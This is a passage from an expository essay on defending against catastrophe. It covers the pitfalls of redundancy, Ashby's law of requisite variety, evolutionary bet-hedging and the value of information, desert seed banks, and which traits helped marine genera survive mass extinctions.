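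Sagan's first point is that adding a component can add a new way for the whole system to fail. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of at least one explosion is about 2.0 per cent and the chance that both fail without exploding is 0.8 per cent, so the total chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 per cent. With four engines, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail without exploding, but the chance of an explosion rises to 3.9 per cent, so two engines are safer. Boeing used a similar analysis, with realistic numbers, when it chose two engines for its 777. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of an exploding engine is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and a larger force is more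 likely to include one. Safety devices can also cause failures, as in 1966, when one broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

Unlike machines, people also behave differently when they know they have a backup. A guard may assume that a colleague will deal with a suspicious noise, which Sagan calls social shirking. People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which he calls overcompensation. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of its booster rockets, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold might impair the seal. Four senior managers at first supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of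 the second ring, and the cold then disabled both rings.

The official inquiry into the disaster instead emphasised pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan thought NASA's own procedures had gradually led people to accept the risk. Sagan's account explains why the official's reminder was so persuasive, and it could be true alongside either of these explanations.

His critics mostly accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. In one of his models, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, and the guards' chances of success are otherwise independent. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed only the form of the penalty, so that each new guard multiplies everyone's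 effectiveness by 0.85. The force then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and never falls to zero. If the multiplier is 0.95, effectiveness rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there for any force of plausible size.

Bunn adds that guards can be more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, and one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. No public data showed which curve was right, so Bunn proposed testing this with mock attacks.

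Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thinks Sagan exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguishes failures that one component causes in another, as on the DC-10, from failures that an outside event causes in several components, as with the volcanic ash. The distinction is useful because shielding components from each other may stop a chain of failures but still leave every component exposed to the ash.

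Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found that infiltration could make hiring more guards counterproductive. In the simulation, shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation did not reduce security directly, but it left the force closer to the point where infiltration could do so. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it cannot show how often real backups do more harm than good. Airliners still have two engines instead of one, which suggests that the first backup is usually worth having.

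### Many causes, few effects

People can build safety margins and backups without knowing what will cause a catastrophe, but they need to know what those measures should protect. Someone who stores food, for example, is assuming that food will be scarce. Resilience can therefore be independent of the hazard only if very different hazards have similar effects.

Many different catastrophes would probably cause the same kinds of damage. A huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war that set cities on fire would all put particles high in the atmosphere, dim the sunlight and ruin harvests, perhaps for years. A solar storm, a cyberattack or a war could each cut off electricity over a large area, and with it clean water and fuel. Pandemics and wars both remove the people who know how to run things. Preparing for the loss of sunlight, infrastructure and people would therefore be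 partial preparation for many disasters, including some that nobody has foreseen.

Human biology gives the argument a firmer basis. The possible causes of catastrophe may be endless, but people die for a limited number of reasons, such as lack of air, water, food or warmth, infection, poisoning, radiation and injury. A new hazard has to kill through one of these or prevent people from having children. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that many paths, some slow and indirect, lead to the same final outcome for humanity. This helps planners only if the paths converge while people can still act, as when three different disasters all cause a food shortage.

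Even then, disasters with the same effect may call for opposite actions. Crowding people into a sports hall with food and blankets saves lives after an earthquake but spreads the disease during a pandemic. The size and duration of an effect also matter, since six months of stored food is not much use in a five-year winter. And an intelligent enemy can look for an effect that the defenders have left out. Bunn makes this point about nuclear security, where attackers may think of a method that the designers did not.

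### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby gave the objection a mathematical form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He began with the case in which a given response never has the same outcome for two disturbances. Each response can then produce the desired outcome for at most one disturbance, so a defender with r responses can secure that outcome against at most r disturbances. The same limit applies to every other outcome, so a defender facing d disturbances must accept at least d/r different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and three responses, there are at least four outcomes, only one of which the defender wanted.

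Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, only variety in responses can reduce variety in outcomes. If the number of possible disturbances is unlimited, no fixed set of responses is enough.

The condition that no outcome repeats within a column is very strict, however, and shared effects violate it. If stored food keeps people alive after an eruption, an impact and a nuclear war, the same outcome appears three times in the food column. If each response can produce the desired outcome for up to k disturbances, r responses can cover up to r × k of them, so with k = 4 three responses might deal with all 12. A society therefore needs enough variety to match the different effects it may face, which is much less than it would need to match every cause. Ashby's result still applies to any effect that none of the society's responses can relieve.

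People can also invent new responses after a disturbance has begun. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon in 1970, the astronauts and engineers on the ground got the crew home partly by adapting equipment for purposes its makers had never intended. *Redundancy as a Strategy in Disaster Response Systems*, a study of three large wildfires, lists cross-functionality, in which people or units can take over one another's work, as a form of redundancy distinct from a plain backup. Because people can improvise with them, tools, spare materials and broad skills are more general than any finished countermeasure, but they help only if enough people survive the initial disturbance and have time to work out what is happening.

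A defence can be more or less general-purpose. It protects against any hazard that has an effect it can relieve and that does not destroy the defence itself. A large food reserve divided among many distant stores would help after any disaster that ruined harvests, including one that nobody had imagined. If trucks had stopped running, the reserve would feed only the people who could reach a store. It would be useless if the disaster poisoned the food or killed everyone.

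## Hedging and sensing in evolution

A food reserve costs money in every year that nobody needs it. Many living things similarly give up something in good years to protect against bad ones. For example, a desert plant whose seeds stay dormant through a wet year misses a chance to reproduce, but it still has live seeds if the following year is dry. Other species respond to signs of coming conditions. Biologists have worked out when each approach does better, and in simple cases they can calculate exactly how many extra offspring a forecast provides.

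### Why averages mislead

If a population of annual plants multiplies by 1.8 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one, and both kinds of year are equally likely, it tends to shrink over time even though its average multiplier is 1.15. One wet year and one dry year together multiply the population by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so after ten of each, 1,000 plants have become about 350.

Long-run growth therefore follows the geometric mean of the multipliers:

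G = l₁^p₁ × l₂^p₂

Here l₁ and l₂ are the multipliers in the two kinds of year, which occur with probabilities p₁ and p₂. In the example G is about 0.95, a decline of 5 per cent a year. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, log G = p₁ log l₁ + p₂ log l₂, so the lineage with the highest average log multiplier grows fastest in the long run. A multiplier of zero in any year makes the product zero, however good the other years are.

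The ordinary average is misleading because a few very lucky populations account for most of it. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 individuals with an average multiplier of 1.005. Good generations multiplied the population by 1.29. The more common the good generations were, the worse the bad ones had to be to keep the average fixed. Once more than half the generations were good, almost every population died out, even though the expected population size kept growing.

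Bet-hedging means accepting a lower average return in exchange for less variation, so that a lineage grows or survives over the long run. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko, 2020) describes two versions. A plant can diversify by producing seeds that germinate at different times, or it can hedge conservatively by producing seeds that all germinate late, when the danger of an early drought has passed, and give up the advantage of a long growing season.

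Hedging matters most for risks that strike the whole population together. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *The fitness value of information*, contrast drought with predation. Predators may take a fairly steady share of a herd each year, even though each animal's fate is uncertain, whereas a drought hits every animal at once. Spreading out reduces this danger. Okabe and colleagues note that a population survives much better if its members live in different places and have their bad years at different times.

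### Matching the split to the odds

Bergstrom and Lachmann start with a population of annual organisms, such as plants, in which each year is wet with probability p₁ or dry with probability p₂, independently of earlier years. Each plant must develop into a wet-year form or a dry-year form before it knows whether the year will be wet or dry. A plant with the right form leaves w₁ offspring in a wet year or w₂ in a dry one. A plant with the wrong form leaves none, and no intermediate form does tolerably well in both kinds of year.

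If a share x of the plants take the wet-year form, the population multiplies by w₁x in a wet year and by w₂(1 − x) in a dry one. Its long-run growth, in logarithms, is

R(x) = p₁ log(w₁x) + p₂ log(w₂(1 − x))

A lineage could get the highest average return by putting every plant into the form with the larger expected number of offspring, but it would then die out in the first year that suited the other form. Its long-run growth rate, R(x), is highest when x, the share of plants in the wet-year form, equals p₁, the probability of a wet year. At that point the slope of R(x) is zero, so p₁/x = p₂/(1 − x), where p₂ is the probability of a dry year. If three quarters of years are wet, three quarters of the plants should take the wet-year form.

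The number of offspring has no effect on the best split. Since log(w₁x) equals log w₁ + log x, changing x does not affect the term containing w₁. Even if a wet year were a hundred times as productive as a dry one, the lineage should still match its split to the probabilities of wet and dry years.

The same formula gives the growth a population loses by misjudging those odds. If one year in ten is dry but only 1 per cent of the plants take the dry-year form, the population's yearly growth factor is about 13 per cent lower than it could be. If one year in a hundred is dry and 10 per cent take that form, it is about 7 per cent lower. Hedging too little therefore reduces growth more than hedging too much by the same factor, and a population that does not hedge at all eventually dies out.

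### The price of a forecast

If the plants have a cue that always reveals the coming year correctly, they can all take the right form. Long-run growth rises to p₁ log w₁ + p₂ log w₂. The best that a blind lineage can achieve is p₁ log(p₁w₁) + p₂ log(p₂w₂). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the value of the cue:

−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂

The offspring numbers drop out again, leaving only the entropy of the environment, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit gained doubles the yearly multiplier. The mutual information between a cue and the environment is how much knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. A perfect cue removes all the uncertainty, so its value in this model equals its mutual information with the environment.

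| Share of wet years | Best blind share of wet-year plants | Value of a perfect forecast | Largest share of offspring worth giving up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 0.81 bits | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 28% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits | 5% |

The last column gives the fitness value of information, which Bergstrom and Lachmann define as the greatest reduction in fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for that information. If a sense organ reduces fitness by more than this, a blind lineage that hedges will outgrow one that predicts.

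The same rule applies to an imperfect cue. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely and the cue is right 80 per cent of the time. When it points to a wet year, 80 per cent of the plants should take the wet-year form and 20 per cent the dry-year form. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the cue provides 0.28 bits of information. The yearly multiplier rises by about 21 per cent, and the plants would break even if using the cue reduced their offspring by about 17 per cent. Prediction therefore replaces hedging gradually as the cue becomes more accurate. With a cue that was right 99 per cent of the time, the lineage would still keep 1 per cent of its plants in the other form.

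Bergstrom and Lachmann explain the link between information and growth with an example of ten equally likely environments. A different form is the only survivor in each. Without information about which environment is coming, a lineage divides its members among all ten forms, and a tenth of them survive. If a cue rules out five of the environments, the lineage needs only five forms, and a fifth of its members survive, twice as many as without the cue.

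The physicist John Kelly had found the same relationship in gambling in 1956. His gambler reinvests all winnings and receives tips that are sometimes wrong. *Information theory and adaptation* (Nemenman, 2011) restates Kelly's result that, in a game with fair odds, the mutual information between the tips and the outcomes sets an upper limit on how fast the gambler's capital can grow. It adds that living things get less than the full benefit if information takes many resources to acquire, arrives late or calls for a response they cannot make.

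The last row of the table shows that a forecast of a one-in-a-hundred-year drought adds little to long-run growth, because the blind hedge reduces growth only slightly in most years. When the drought comes, however, 99 per cent of the plants die. A lineage can regrow from the remainder, but no human society would accept that as a defence. The calculation also assumes a large population. In a group of 50 plants, a 1 per cent hedge would contain no plants about 60 per cent of the time.

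### When information is worth less

The wrong form is rarely fatal in nature, so Bergstrom and Lachmann analyse a case in which a mismatched organism still has some offspring. Suppose a well-matched plant has a fitness of 1, a dry-year plant in a wet year 0.65, and a wet-year plant in a dry year 0.35. A lineage that cannot predict the year's weather should then hedge by producing both forms only if between 55 and 84 per cent of years are wet, and otherwise produce a single form.

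If 70 per cent of years are wet, a perfect cue carries 0.88 bits of information. It would raise the yearly multiplier by 84 per cent if mismatches were fatal. With these milder penalties, the cue raises the multiplier by only 29 per cent, because a lineage without it already does fairly well.

A weak cue can still be worth exactly its mutual information if the lineage keeps some members in every form both with and without the cue. Here that requires the cue to leave the chance of a wet year between 55 and 84 per cent. Cues that push the chance outside this range are worth less than their mutual information, and some are worth nothing. If only 30 per cent of years are wet, for example, the lineage produces only dry-year plants, and a cue that raises the chance to 40 per cent is worthless because the lineage would still produce only dry-year plants.

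Mutual information remains an upper bound on the value of a cue, whatever the payoffs. Bergstrom and Lachmann prove this for a perfect cue by comparing an informed lineage with a blind one that imitates it. The blind lineage divides its members among the informed lineage's responses, in proportion to how often each cue appears. If a cue appears a quarter of the time, at least a quarter of the blind lineage's members will respond correctly when it does, so that year the blind lineage multiplies by at least a quarter of the informed lineage's growth factor. Over many years, its average log growth rate therefore falls short of the informed lineage's by at most the entropy of the cue. This means we can put an upper limit on a forecast's value from how much it reveals, without knowing how bad the disaster would be.

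Organisms may also need time to change form after conditions shift. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, modelled populations that switch gradually between two forms. When the overall shares of each form and each environment were held fixed, more information always meant faster growth, but each extra bit added less than the one before.

### Seeds that wait in the Sonoran Desert

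Some of the best field evidence for hedging comes from the Sonoran Desert. Since 1982, researchers in Tucson, Arizona, have followed winter annuals, small plants that germinate after autumn and winter rain, flower in spring and die before the heat of May. If every seedling of a species dies, only the seeds that stayed dormant can produce plants in future years.

*Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable, 2016) covers 12 species. Fieldworkers visited the plots about a week after each rain, mapped the new seedlings and followed them until they died, recording how many seeds were produced by those that survived to reproduce. From 1990 they also counted the ungerminated seeds in soil samples. On average, 69 per cent of living seeds germinated each year in *Erodium texanum*, a relative of the geranium, but only 9 per cent did in *Evax multicaulis*,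 a tiny relative of the daisy. The other species fell in between.

To test whether these fractions made sense as hedges, Gremer and colleagues built a computer model of each species from 32 years of plant records. They drew years at random and let rare variants with different germination habits compete against the rest until no variant could spread. The predicted germination fractions correlated at 0.65 with the real ones, a moderately good fit for so few species. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (Cuello, Gremer and colleagues, 2019) used rainfall to predict seed production in ten species, and its model accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in germination fractions.

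In the rainfall model, seed survival underground had the most influence on how much a species hedged. About 83 per cent of dormant *Evax* seeds survived from one year to the next, the highest rate of the ten species, and *Evax* also hedged the most. Species that could reproduce in dry years hedged less, while those that produced an exceptional number of seeds in wet years hedged more. The University of Arizona Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* likewise reports lower germination in species whose success varies more from year to year.

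The plants also predict. In all 12 species, more seeds tended to germinate in years when seedlings went on to do well, although the relationship was often weak. Gremer and colleagues simulated a variant whose germination rose and fell from year to year as the real plants' had, and tested whether it could spread among plants that germinated the same fraction of their seeds every year. It could in nine species. In the other three, including both species of *Erodium*, the constant fraction did better, so responding to a cue can be worse than ignoring it.

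An imaginary variant with perfect foresight did far better still. When it was rare and competing with plants that kept a constant fraction, its numbers grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.35 a year. Real cues therefore leave much uncertainty, and the plants combine prediction with hedging.

Both models tended to predict more germination than the researchers observed. Gremer and colleagues suggest that the plants may be hedging against droughts too rare to appear in 30 years of records. But the models also left out familiar dangers such as disease and seed-eating animals, and genetic constraints may prevent a species from reaching the best germination fraction. The lower germination is therefore not good evidence that these plants are adapted to rare events missing from the records.

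### Hedges that encourage risk

One hedge can make another unnecessary. In the models of ten Brink and colleagues, plants that used seed dormancy to spread germination over several years could have their seeds germinate early in the season, which was risky but gave the seedlings longer to grow. If an early frost or drought killed that year's seedlings, others would follow from the seed bank in later years. Spreading germination within a season, however, increased the need for dormancy, because it lowered the yield of a good year and did not help seedlings in a year that was bad throughout.

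A protected reserve may also make a population less stable. Classical theory predicts that natural selection will favour variants whose numbers fluctuate less. But Kim (2023), in *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size fluctuation*, modelled a population with a sheltered part, such as a seed bank, and found that variants that widened these fluctuations could spread if crowding limited growth only weakly. The result is theoretical and depends on that condition, but it resembles Sagan's worry that people with a backup take more risks.

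### Growth is not the same as survival

Okabe and colleagues work through a case with milder stakes than the wet-year and dry-year forms. A parent divides its offspring between two habitats. The risky one multiplies its share by 0.7 with probability 1/3 and by 1.2 with probability 2/3. The safe one always multiplies its share by 0.98. If f is the share in the risky habitat, the whole lineage multiplies by

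0.7f + 0.98(1 − f) in a bad generation and 1.2f + 0.98(1 − f) in a good one.

A lineage living entirely in the safe habitat shrinks by 2 per cent per generation. In the risky habitat, its average growth is 3.3 per cent, but its geometric mean growth is only about 0.27 per cent. The geometric mean peaks at about 0.35 per cent when f, the share of the lineage in the risky habitat, is close to 85 per cent. Average growth then falls to 2.5 per cent, but the lineage grows faster in the long run because it keeps some members in the safe habitat, even though it would die out if it lived only there. After 1,000 generations, the typical mixed lineage would be about 33 times its original size, compared with 14 times for one entirely in the risky habitat.

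In simulations of this case, a mixture also improved the chance of survival, but the best mixture depended on how many generations the researchers waited before counting the survivors.

More surprisingly, they found that a higher geometric mean doesn't always bring a higher chance of survival. They compared three populations that each started with 100 individuals and had the same geometric mean, about 0.775. Each generation, one population was multiplied by 0.8 or 0.75 with equal odds, another by 0.6 or 1.0, and the most variable by 0.5 or 1.2. After about 15 generations, the most variable population was the most likely to have survived. All three were bound to die out because their geometric means were below 1, and a population in steady decline has little chance of a run of good generations that delays extinction.

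The ranking of two strategies can also reverse with time. A hedging population that multiplied by 0.8 or 0.79 each generation survived better for the first 30 generations than a specialist that multiplied by 0.6 or 1.0. After 40 generations the specialist was ahead, despite its lower geometric mean, but the difference was so small that confirming it took a million simulated populations. By generation 40, at most about 1 per cent of the hedging populations could have been left.

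Okabe and colleagues still consider the geometric mean a useful guide, and their clearest reversals come from populations with no long-term future. But the results matter for defence against catastrophe, where the aim may be to keep some people alive for a fixed period rather than to maximise growth indefinitely. A group whose supplies are running out might reasonably take a gamble that would be foolish for a group with lasting supplies.

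### Conditions that recur

Natural selection can tune a hedge only to conditions that recur. Suppose a lineage kept 1 per cent of its members in a form that was suited to an event that had never happened but left no offspring in ordinary years. The lineage would grow 1 per cent more slowly than a rival without the hedge. If the two started with equal numbers, the rival would outnumber it by about 23,000 to one after 1,000 years. In a population of ordinary size, the hedged lineage would probably have vanished before the event occurred.

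A hedge that suits past conditions may be of little use when they change. Cuello, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting precipitation regimes influence optimal germination strategies*, simulated the ten desert species under drier and more variable rainfall. They then let each species switch instantly to the best germination fraction for the new climate, which is far faster than real evolution. This helped only marginally, and only when the change in rainfall was small or moderate. A fall in average rainfall did more damage than an increase in variability. Ortiz-Ross (2025), in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, explains that dormancy protects a species against the occasional bad year, but the plants still need a certain amount of water to survive, so dormancy doesn't help if good years become too rare.

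People can estimate the odds of events that have never happened, so they can build hedges that natural selection could not. They still need some idea of the odds to decide how large a hedge should be. Evolution has partly avoided this problem in the immune system, which generates a variety of defences before it meets a particular germ.

A seed bank also protects against hazards other than the droughts that shaped it, because seeds underground survive a failed season whether drought, frost or grazing animals killed the seedlings. But they do not last indefinitely. At the survival rates that Cuello and colleagues used in 2019, about 39 per cent of dormant *Evax* seeds would remain after five years, compared with about 0.15 per cent for *Monoptilon bellioides*, the species with the least durable seeds. Defences that evolved against ordinary bad years may therefore let a lineage survive an unprecedented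 shock, such as a mass extinction, if the shock has a familiar effect and ends before the reserve runs out.

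## What survived the mass extinctions

Mass extinctions show how living things fare against shocks for which natural selection could not have prepared them. The five largest of the past 500 million years occurred about 443, 372, 252, 201 and 66 million years ago. The American palaeontologist David Raup (1981), in *Extinction*, estimated that the average marine invertebrate species lasts about 11 million years, so most species never live through a mass extinction. Experience of one would also have been a poor guide to the next. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, link two of the five with rapid warming, two with cooling and the most recent with an asteroid impact.

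Most of the evidence comes from shelled sea animals, which fossilise well. Researchers usually count genera, which are groups of closely related species, and a genus survives if any of its species does.

### Traits that stopped helping

In 1986 the palaeontologist David Jablonski published a study of bivalves (clams, mussels and their relatives) and sea snails from the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of North America. He compared the genera that lasted longest in ordinary times with those that survived the end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago. In ordinary times, having several species helped a genus last, as did having species that each lived along a long stretch of coast. Jablonski's *Extinction and the Spatial Dynamics of Biodiversity* reports that genera with both advantages typically lasted 130 million years and genera with neither lasted 32 million. In the mass extinction, these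 advantages made no measurable difference to survival, alone or combined.

*Mass extinctions and macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2005) lists other traits that stopped predicting survival, including local abundance, body size and way of feeding. For example, cockles and other bivalves that live buried in the seabed had outlasted scallops and others that live on its surface, but the two groups suffered about equally in each of the last three mass extinctions. Shortly before the end-Cretaceous extinction, many lineages of snails and sea urchins had independently evolved larvae that do not feed on plankton. The type of larva did not affect survival in the extinction, and several more lineages evolved non-feeding larvae afterwards.

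A genus was still more likely to survive if its species together covered a wide area. Jablonski later updated the data to cover 289 bivalve genera worldwide and counted how many of 16 coastal regions each had lived in. The extinction removed 70 per cent of the genera that lived in one or two regions, but 20 per cent of those that lived in eight or more. Genera with many species also seemed to do better, but only because they tended to be widespread. Once he accounted for range, the number of species had no detectable effect. A wide range seems to have protected a genus equally well whether it came from a few far-ranging species or many local ones, though Jablonski thinks this needs more study. Among sea urchins, however, other researchers found that wide-ranging genera survived no better than the rest. Jablonski suspects that the way those researchers classified the animals may explain the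 result.

A trait can also disappear without having made species more likely to die out. The rudists, bivalves with conical shells and an unusual hinge, all died out at the end of the Cretaceous. Jablonski argues that this was probably because most rudist genera lived in few places, not because of the hinge. Bivalve orders whose typical genus lived in one or two regions lost a median of 93 per cent of their genera, compared with 32 per cent for orders with wider-ranging genera.

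### How much a wide range helps

Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk during background and mass extinction*, looked for the same pattern in a worldwide database of seabed invertebrates covering about 500 million years. Wide-ranging genera survived better during the great majority of that time, even after the researchers allowed for abundance and number of species, but range made less difference in mass extinctions. They explain that a worldwide disturbance can strike animals with similar bodies and habits everywhere at once, so even a genus that lives in many places may have no members out of reach.

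*Marine extinction risk shaped by trait–environment interactions over 500 million years* pools earlier studies of bivalves and snails. In those studies, the odds of survival were on average three times as high for wide-ranging groups as for narrow-ranging ones. If half the narrow-ranging genera survived an extinction, for example, about three quarters of the wide-ranging ones would.

Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023) re-examined the question in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, using 6,562 genera from five classes of animals. Their method allows for the chance that a genus was alive in a period from which none of its fossils have been found. In ordinary times, a narrow range greatly increased the risk of extinction in all five classes. In mass extinctions, the effect weakened in bivalves and snails, and it was no longer statistically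 significant in trilobites or in two classes of brachiopods, shellfish that look like clams. But in those last three classes, the best-fitting statistical model gave range the same effect in both kinds of period, so the advantage of a wide range may have shrunk without disappearing.

A wide geographic range may be a less reliable defence on land. According to the University of Bath (2015), Dunhill and Wills mapped where land animals lived before and after the end-Triassic extinction, 201 million years ago, and found that a wide range stopped protecting them. Many diverse and widespread groups of crocodile-like animals died out.

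The shape of a range matters as well as its size. *Paleogeography modulates marine extinction risk throughout the Phanerozoic* (Malanoski, Finnegan and colleagues, 2025) combined reconstructions of ancient coastlines with more than 300,000 fossils from over 12,000 genera (University of Oxford, 2026). Marine animals around islands, in inland seas or along east–west coasts, where they could not easily reach a cooler or warmer latitude, died out more often than those along north–south coasts. The difference was larger during mass extinctions. A thousand kilometres of coast at one latitude would therefore offer less protection from a change in climate than the same length running north to south.

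### Bad genes or bad luck

Raup asked whether extinct groups had bad genes or bad luck. He took the trilobites as a test case. They made up about three quarters of known animal species in the Cambrian period, and they had all died out by about 350 million years after it began. He first supposed that every species had the same chance, μ, of dying out in any million years, and the same chance of splitting into two species. The probability that a group starting with *a* species has died out after *t* million years is then

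P = (μt / (1 + μt))ᵃ

With Raup's estimates of μ = 0.09, t = 350 and a = 6,000, the probability of the trilobites dying out through ordinary bad luck is roughly one in 10⁸¹, which effectively rules out that explanation. Their extinction becomes plausible if they had a modest disadvantage, with species lasting 14 to 28 per cent less time than those of other marine invertebrates.

He then simulated occasional catastrophes that killed species at random. The imaginary trilobites survived every run, even when they started with only 750 species. Raup concluded that bad genes were the more reasonable explanation, provided that estimates of how many species had lived, and for how long, were roughly right.

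In another simulation, he killed everything on land and in fresh water within a chosen distance of a random point. A disaster that covered half the Earth removed an average of only 12 per cent of today's families of land vertebrates and freshwater fish, because most families also live in the other half. Geographic spread therefore protects families well, but only if the disaster leaves part of the Earth unharmed.

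Extinctions caused by bad luck should leave a different pattern of survivors from those caused by bad genes. If a catastrophe killed species at random and independently, genera with many species would survive much more often than genera with one. Suppose three quarters of all species die. A genus with one species has a 25 per cent chance of survival, while a genus with five has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁵). After accounting for geographic range, Jablonski found no benefit from having more species at the end of the Cretaceous. This suggests that related species in the same region tended to die together, a common-cause failure like the flood that disabled Fukushima's backup generators. If the victims had simply been less fit, the traits that helped in ordinary times should have helped again, but most did not.

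Raup later used the term "nonconstructive selectivity" for a pattern between these two, in which survival is selective but depends on features that have little to do with success in ordinary times. Jablonski thinks this pattern fits most of the evidence from the five great extinctions. He adds that a new genus probably does not inherit the range of the genus it came from. Lineages that survive one mass extinction can therefore gradually lose the advantage that saved them.

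### Life after the impact

The end-Cretaceous extinction is the best case for studying how other traits might have helped, because researchers know a good deal about what caused it. An asteroid six miles wide hit the shallow sea off Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula (Clark, 2026, *How Life Recovered from Earth's Worst One-day Disaster*). Dust and soot then blocked sunlight, which kept plants and plankton from growing.

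Small size is the best supported of these traits, but only in some groups. Payne and colleagues report that larger fish, lizards and snakes were more likely to die out than smaller ones, while size made no difference among bivalves and snails. Small animals need less food and can hide more easily, which may explain the pattern in vertebrates.

The case that dormancy helped species survive is good but unproven. Diatoms, single-celled algae that need light, survived the impact better than much other plankton, and many can sink to the seabed and rest until conditions improve. They evolved this ability to cope with seasonal shortages of light and nutrients, much as desert plants evolved dormant seeds to hedge against drought. Jablonski describes two problems with this explanation. Most studies of modern diatoms found that their resting cells last only a few years, so the darkness would have had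 to be brief, although one study found that they could last decades. Resting cells are also more common in coastal species than in those of the open ocean, so some other feature of coastal life may have saved them.

When photosynthesis stops, some animals can still eat dead leaves, wood and carcasses, and predators can eat those animals. Later studies did not confirm an earlier finding that sea animals that feed on dead matter survived the impact unusually well, but it remains plausible that this diet helped animals on land and in fresh water. Among four-limbed animals, diet, small bodies, freshwater habitats, large populations and wide ranges are correlated, so researchers cannot easily tell which of them mattered.

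Direct evidence that shelter and generalist diets helped animals survive is weaker still. A burrow could have protected an animal from heat and cold, and an animal that eats many things is less likely to lose all its food at once. Clark describes thousands of newly reported traces from Colorado that span the transition, including burrows, nests and the marks of flesh-eating beetles on bone. These traces are good evidence of how animals behaved, but not of whether they needed burrows to survive. Among marine invertebrates, how an animal fed did not predict whether its genus survived.

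Other proposals are more speculative. Daniel (2026), in *A fossil feather from the age of dinosaurs may explain why only some birds survived*, reports on a single, exceptionally well-preserved feather. Live Science's *Did fungi give mammals an evolutionary edge after the dinosaur-killing asteroid hit?* covers the hypothesis that fungi spread widely after the impact and that mammals resisted infection better than reptiles because of their warm bodies. Each proposal may be right, but an explanation for the fate of one group in one event is hard to test.

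### From molluscs to people

Researchers who look for lessons in these extinctions already know which groups survived. If they tested 20 irrelevant traits at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, they could expect one to look useful by chance. The evidence for a genus's wide geographic range is more convincing than that for the other traits, because it helped many different groups survive several mass extinctions with different causes.

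The fossil record is also biased towards survival. Raup fitted a curve to the sizes of past extinctions and extended it to events that would kill every species. The curve implied about 1.8 such events in 590 million years, and so roughly a one-in-six chance of none. But if one had happened, nobody would be here to study the fossils, so life's survival so far is weak evidence that total extinctions are rare.

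The survival of a lineage is a very low standard for human defence. Raup estimated that an extinction that removes 30 per cent of marine families kills about 87 per cent of species, because a family survives if a single species does. A species can also survive the deaths of nearly all its members, so humans would count as survivors in a fossil database even if only a few thousand of eight billion people remained.

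Survivors of the initial shock may still die out later. In one of Raup's simulations, a catastrophe cut a group from 18 species to six, and a much smaller extinction eliminated the group 18 million years later. Some real groups have also survived a mass extinction but disappeared within a few million years. Jablonski found that the later fate of 182 orders of marine invertebrates was unrelated to how many of their genera had survived, so something about the recovery itself must matter.

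In *The Extinction Risk–Range Change Relationship*, Straube, Steinbauer and colleagues (2026) studied 1,215 genera of marine animals over the past 23 million years, a period without a mass extinction. Genera that lost much of their range were more likely to die out, but among genera with the same remaining range, the size of the loss made little difference. The best predictions used both the remaining range and the size of the loss. If the same holds for people, their prospects after a catastrophe would depend more on how many places still had survivors than on the proportion of the world that had been lost.

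Humanity is a single species, unlike a genus of clams, and the evidence on whether a wide geographic range protects single species is mixed. Jablonski cites research showing that it helped species survive the late Devonian extinction, and other research showing that it did not help European bivalves at the end of the Triassic. People live on every continent, which protects humanity well against a regional disaster, but they have much the same biology everywhere, so a new disease could threaten them all. Many also depend on the same trade and power networks, which is another shared weakness.

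Unlike clams, people can work out what is happening, move supplies, build shelters and perhaps produce food without sunlight. Biological traits such as small size are therefore largely irrelevant to how people should prepare. However, most of these human abilities require organised groups with working equipment.

The best-supported lesson for human defence is therefore to spread people and supplies among places with different conditions. Each place should be able to support itself, since a settlement that needs regular deliveries would fail along with its supplier. Some species survived by lying dormant or through food chains based on dead matter, which suggests keeping reserves and food sources that do not need sunlight. The traits that had made sea animals successful for millions of years were mostly useless when the asteroid hit, so the countries that do best in ordinary times may not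 do best in a catastrophe.

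## Refuges, food reserves and recovery after collapse

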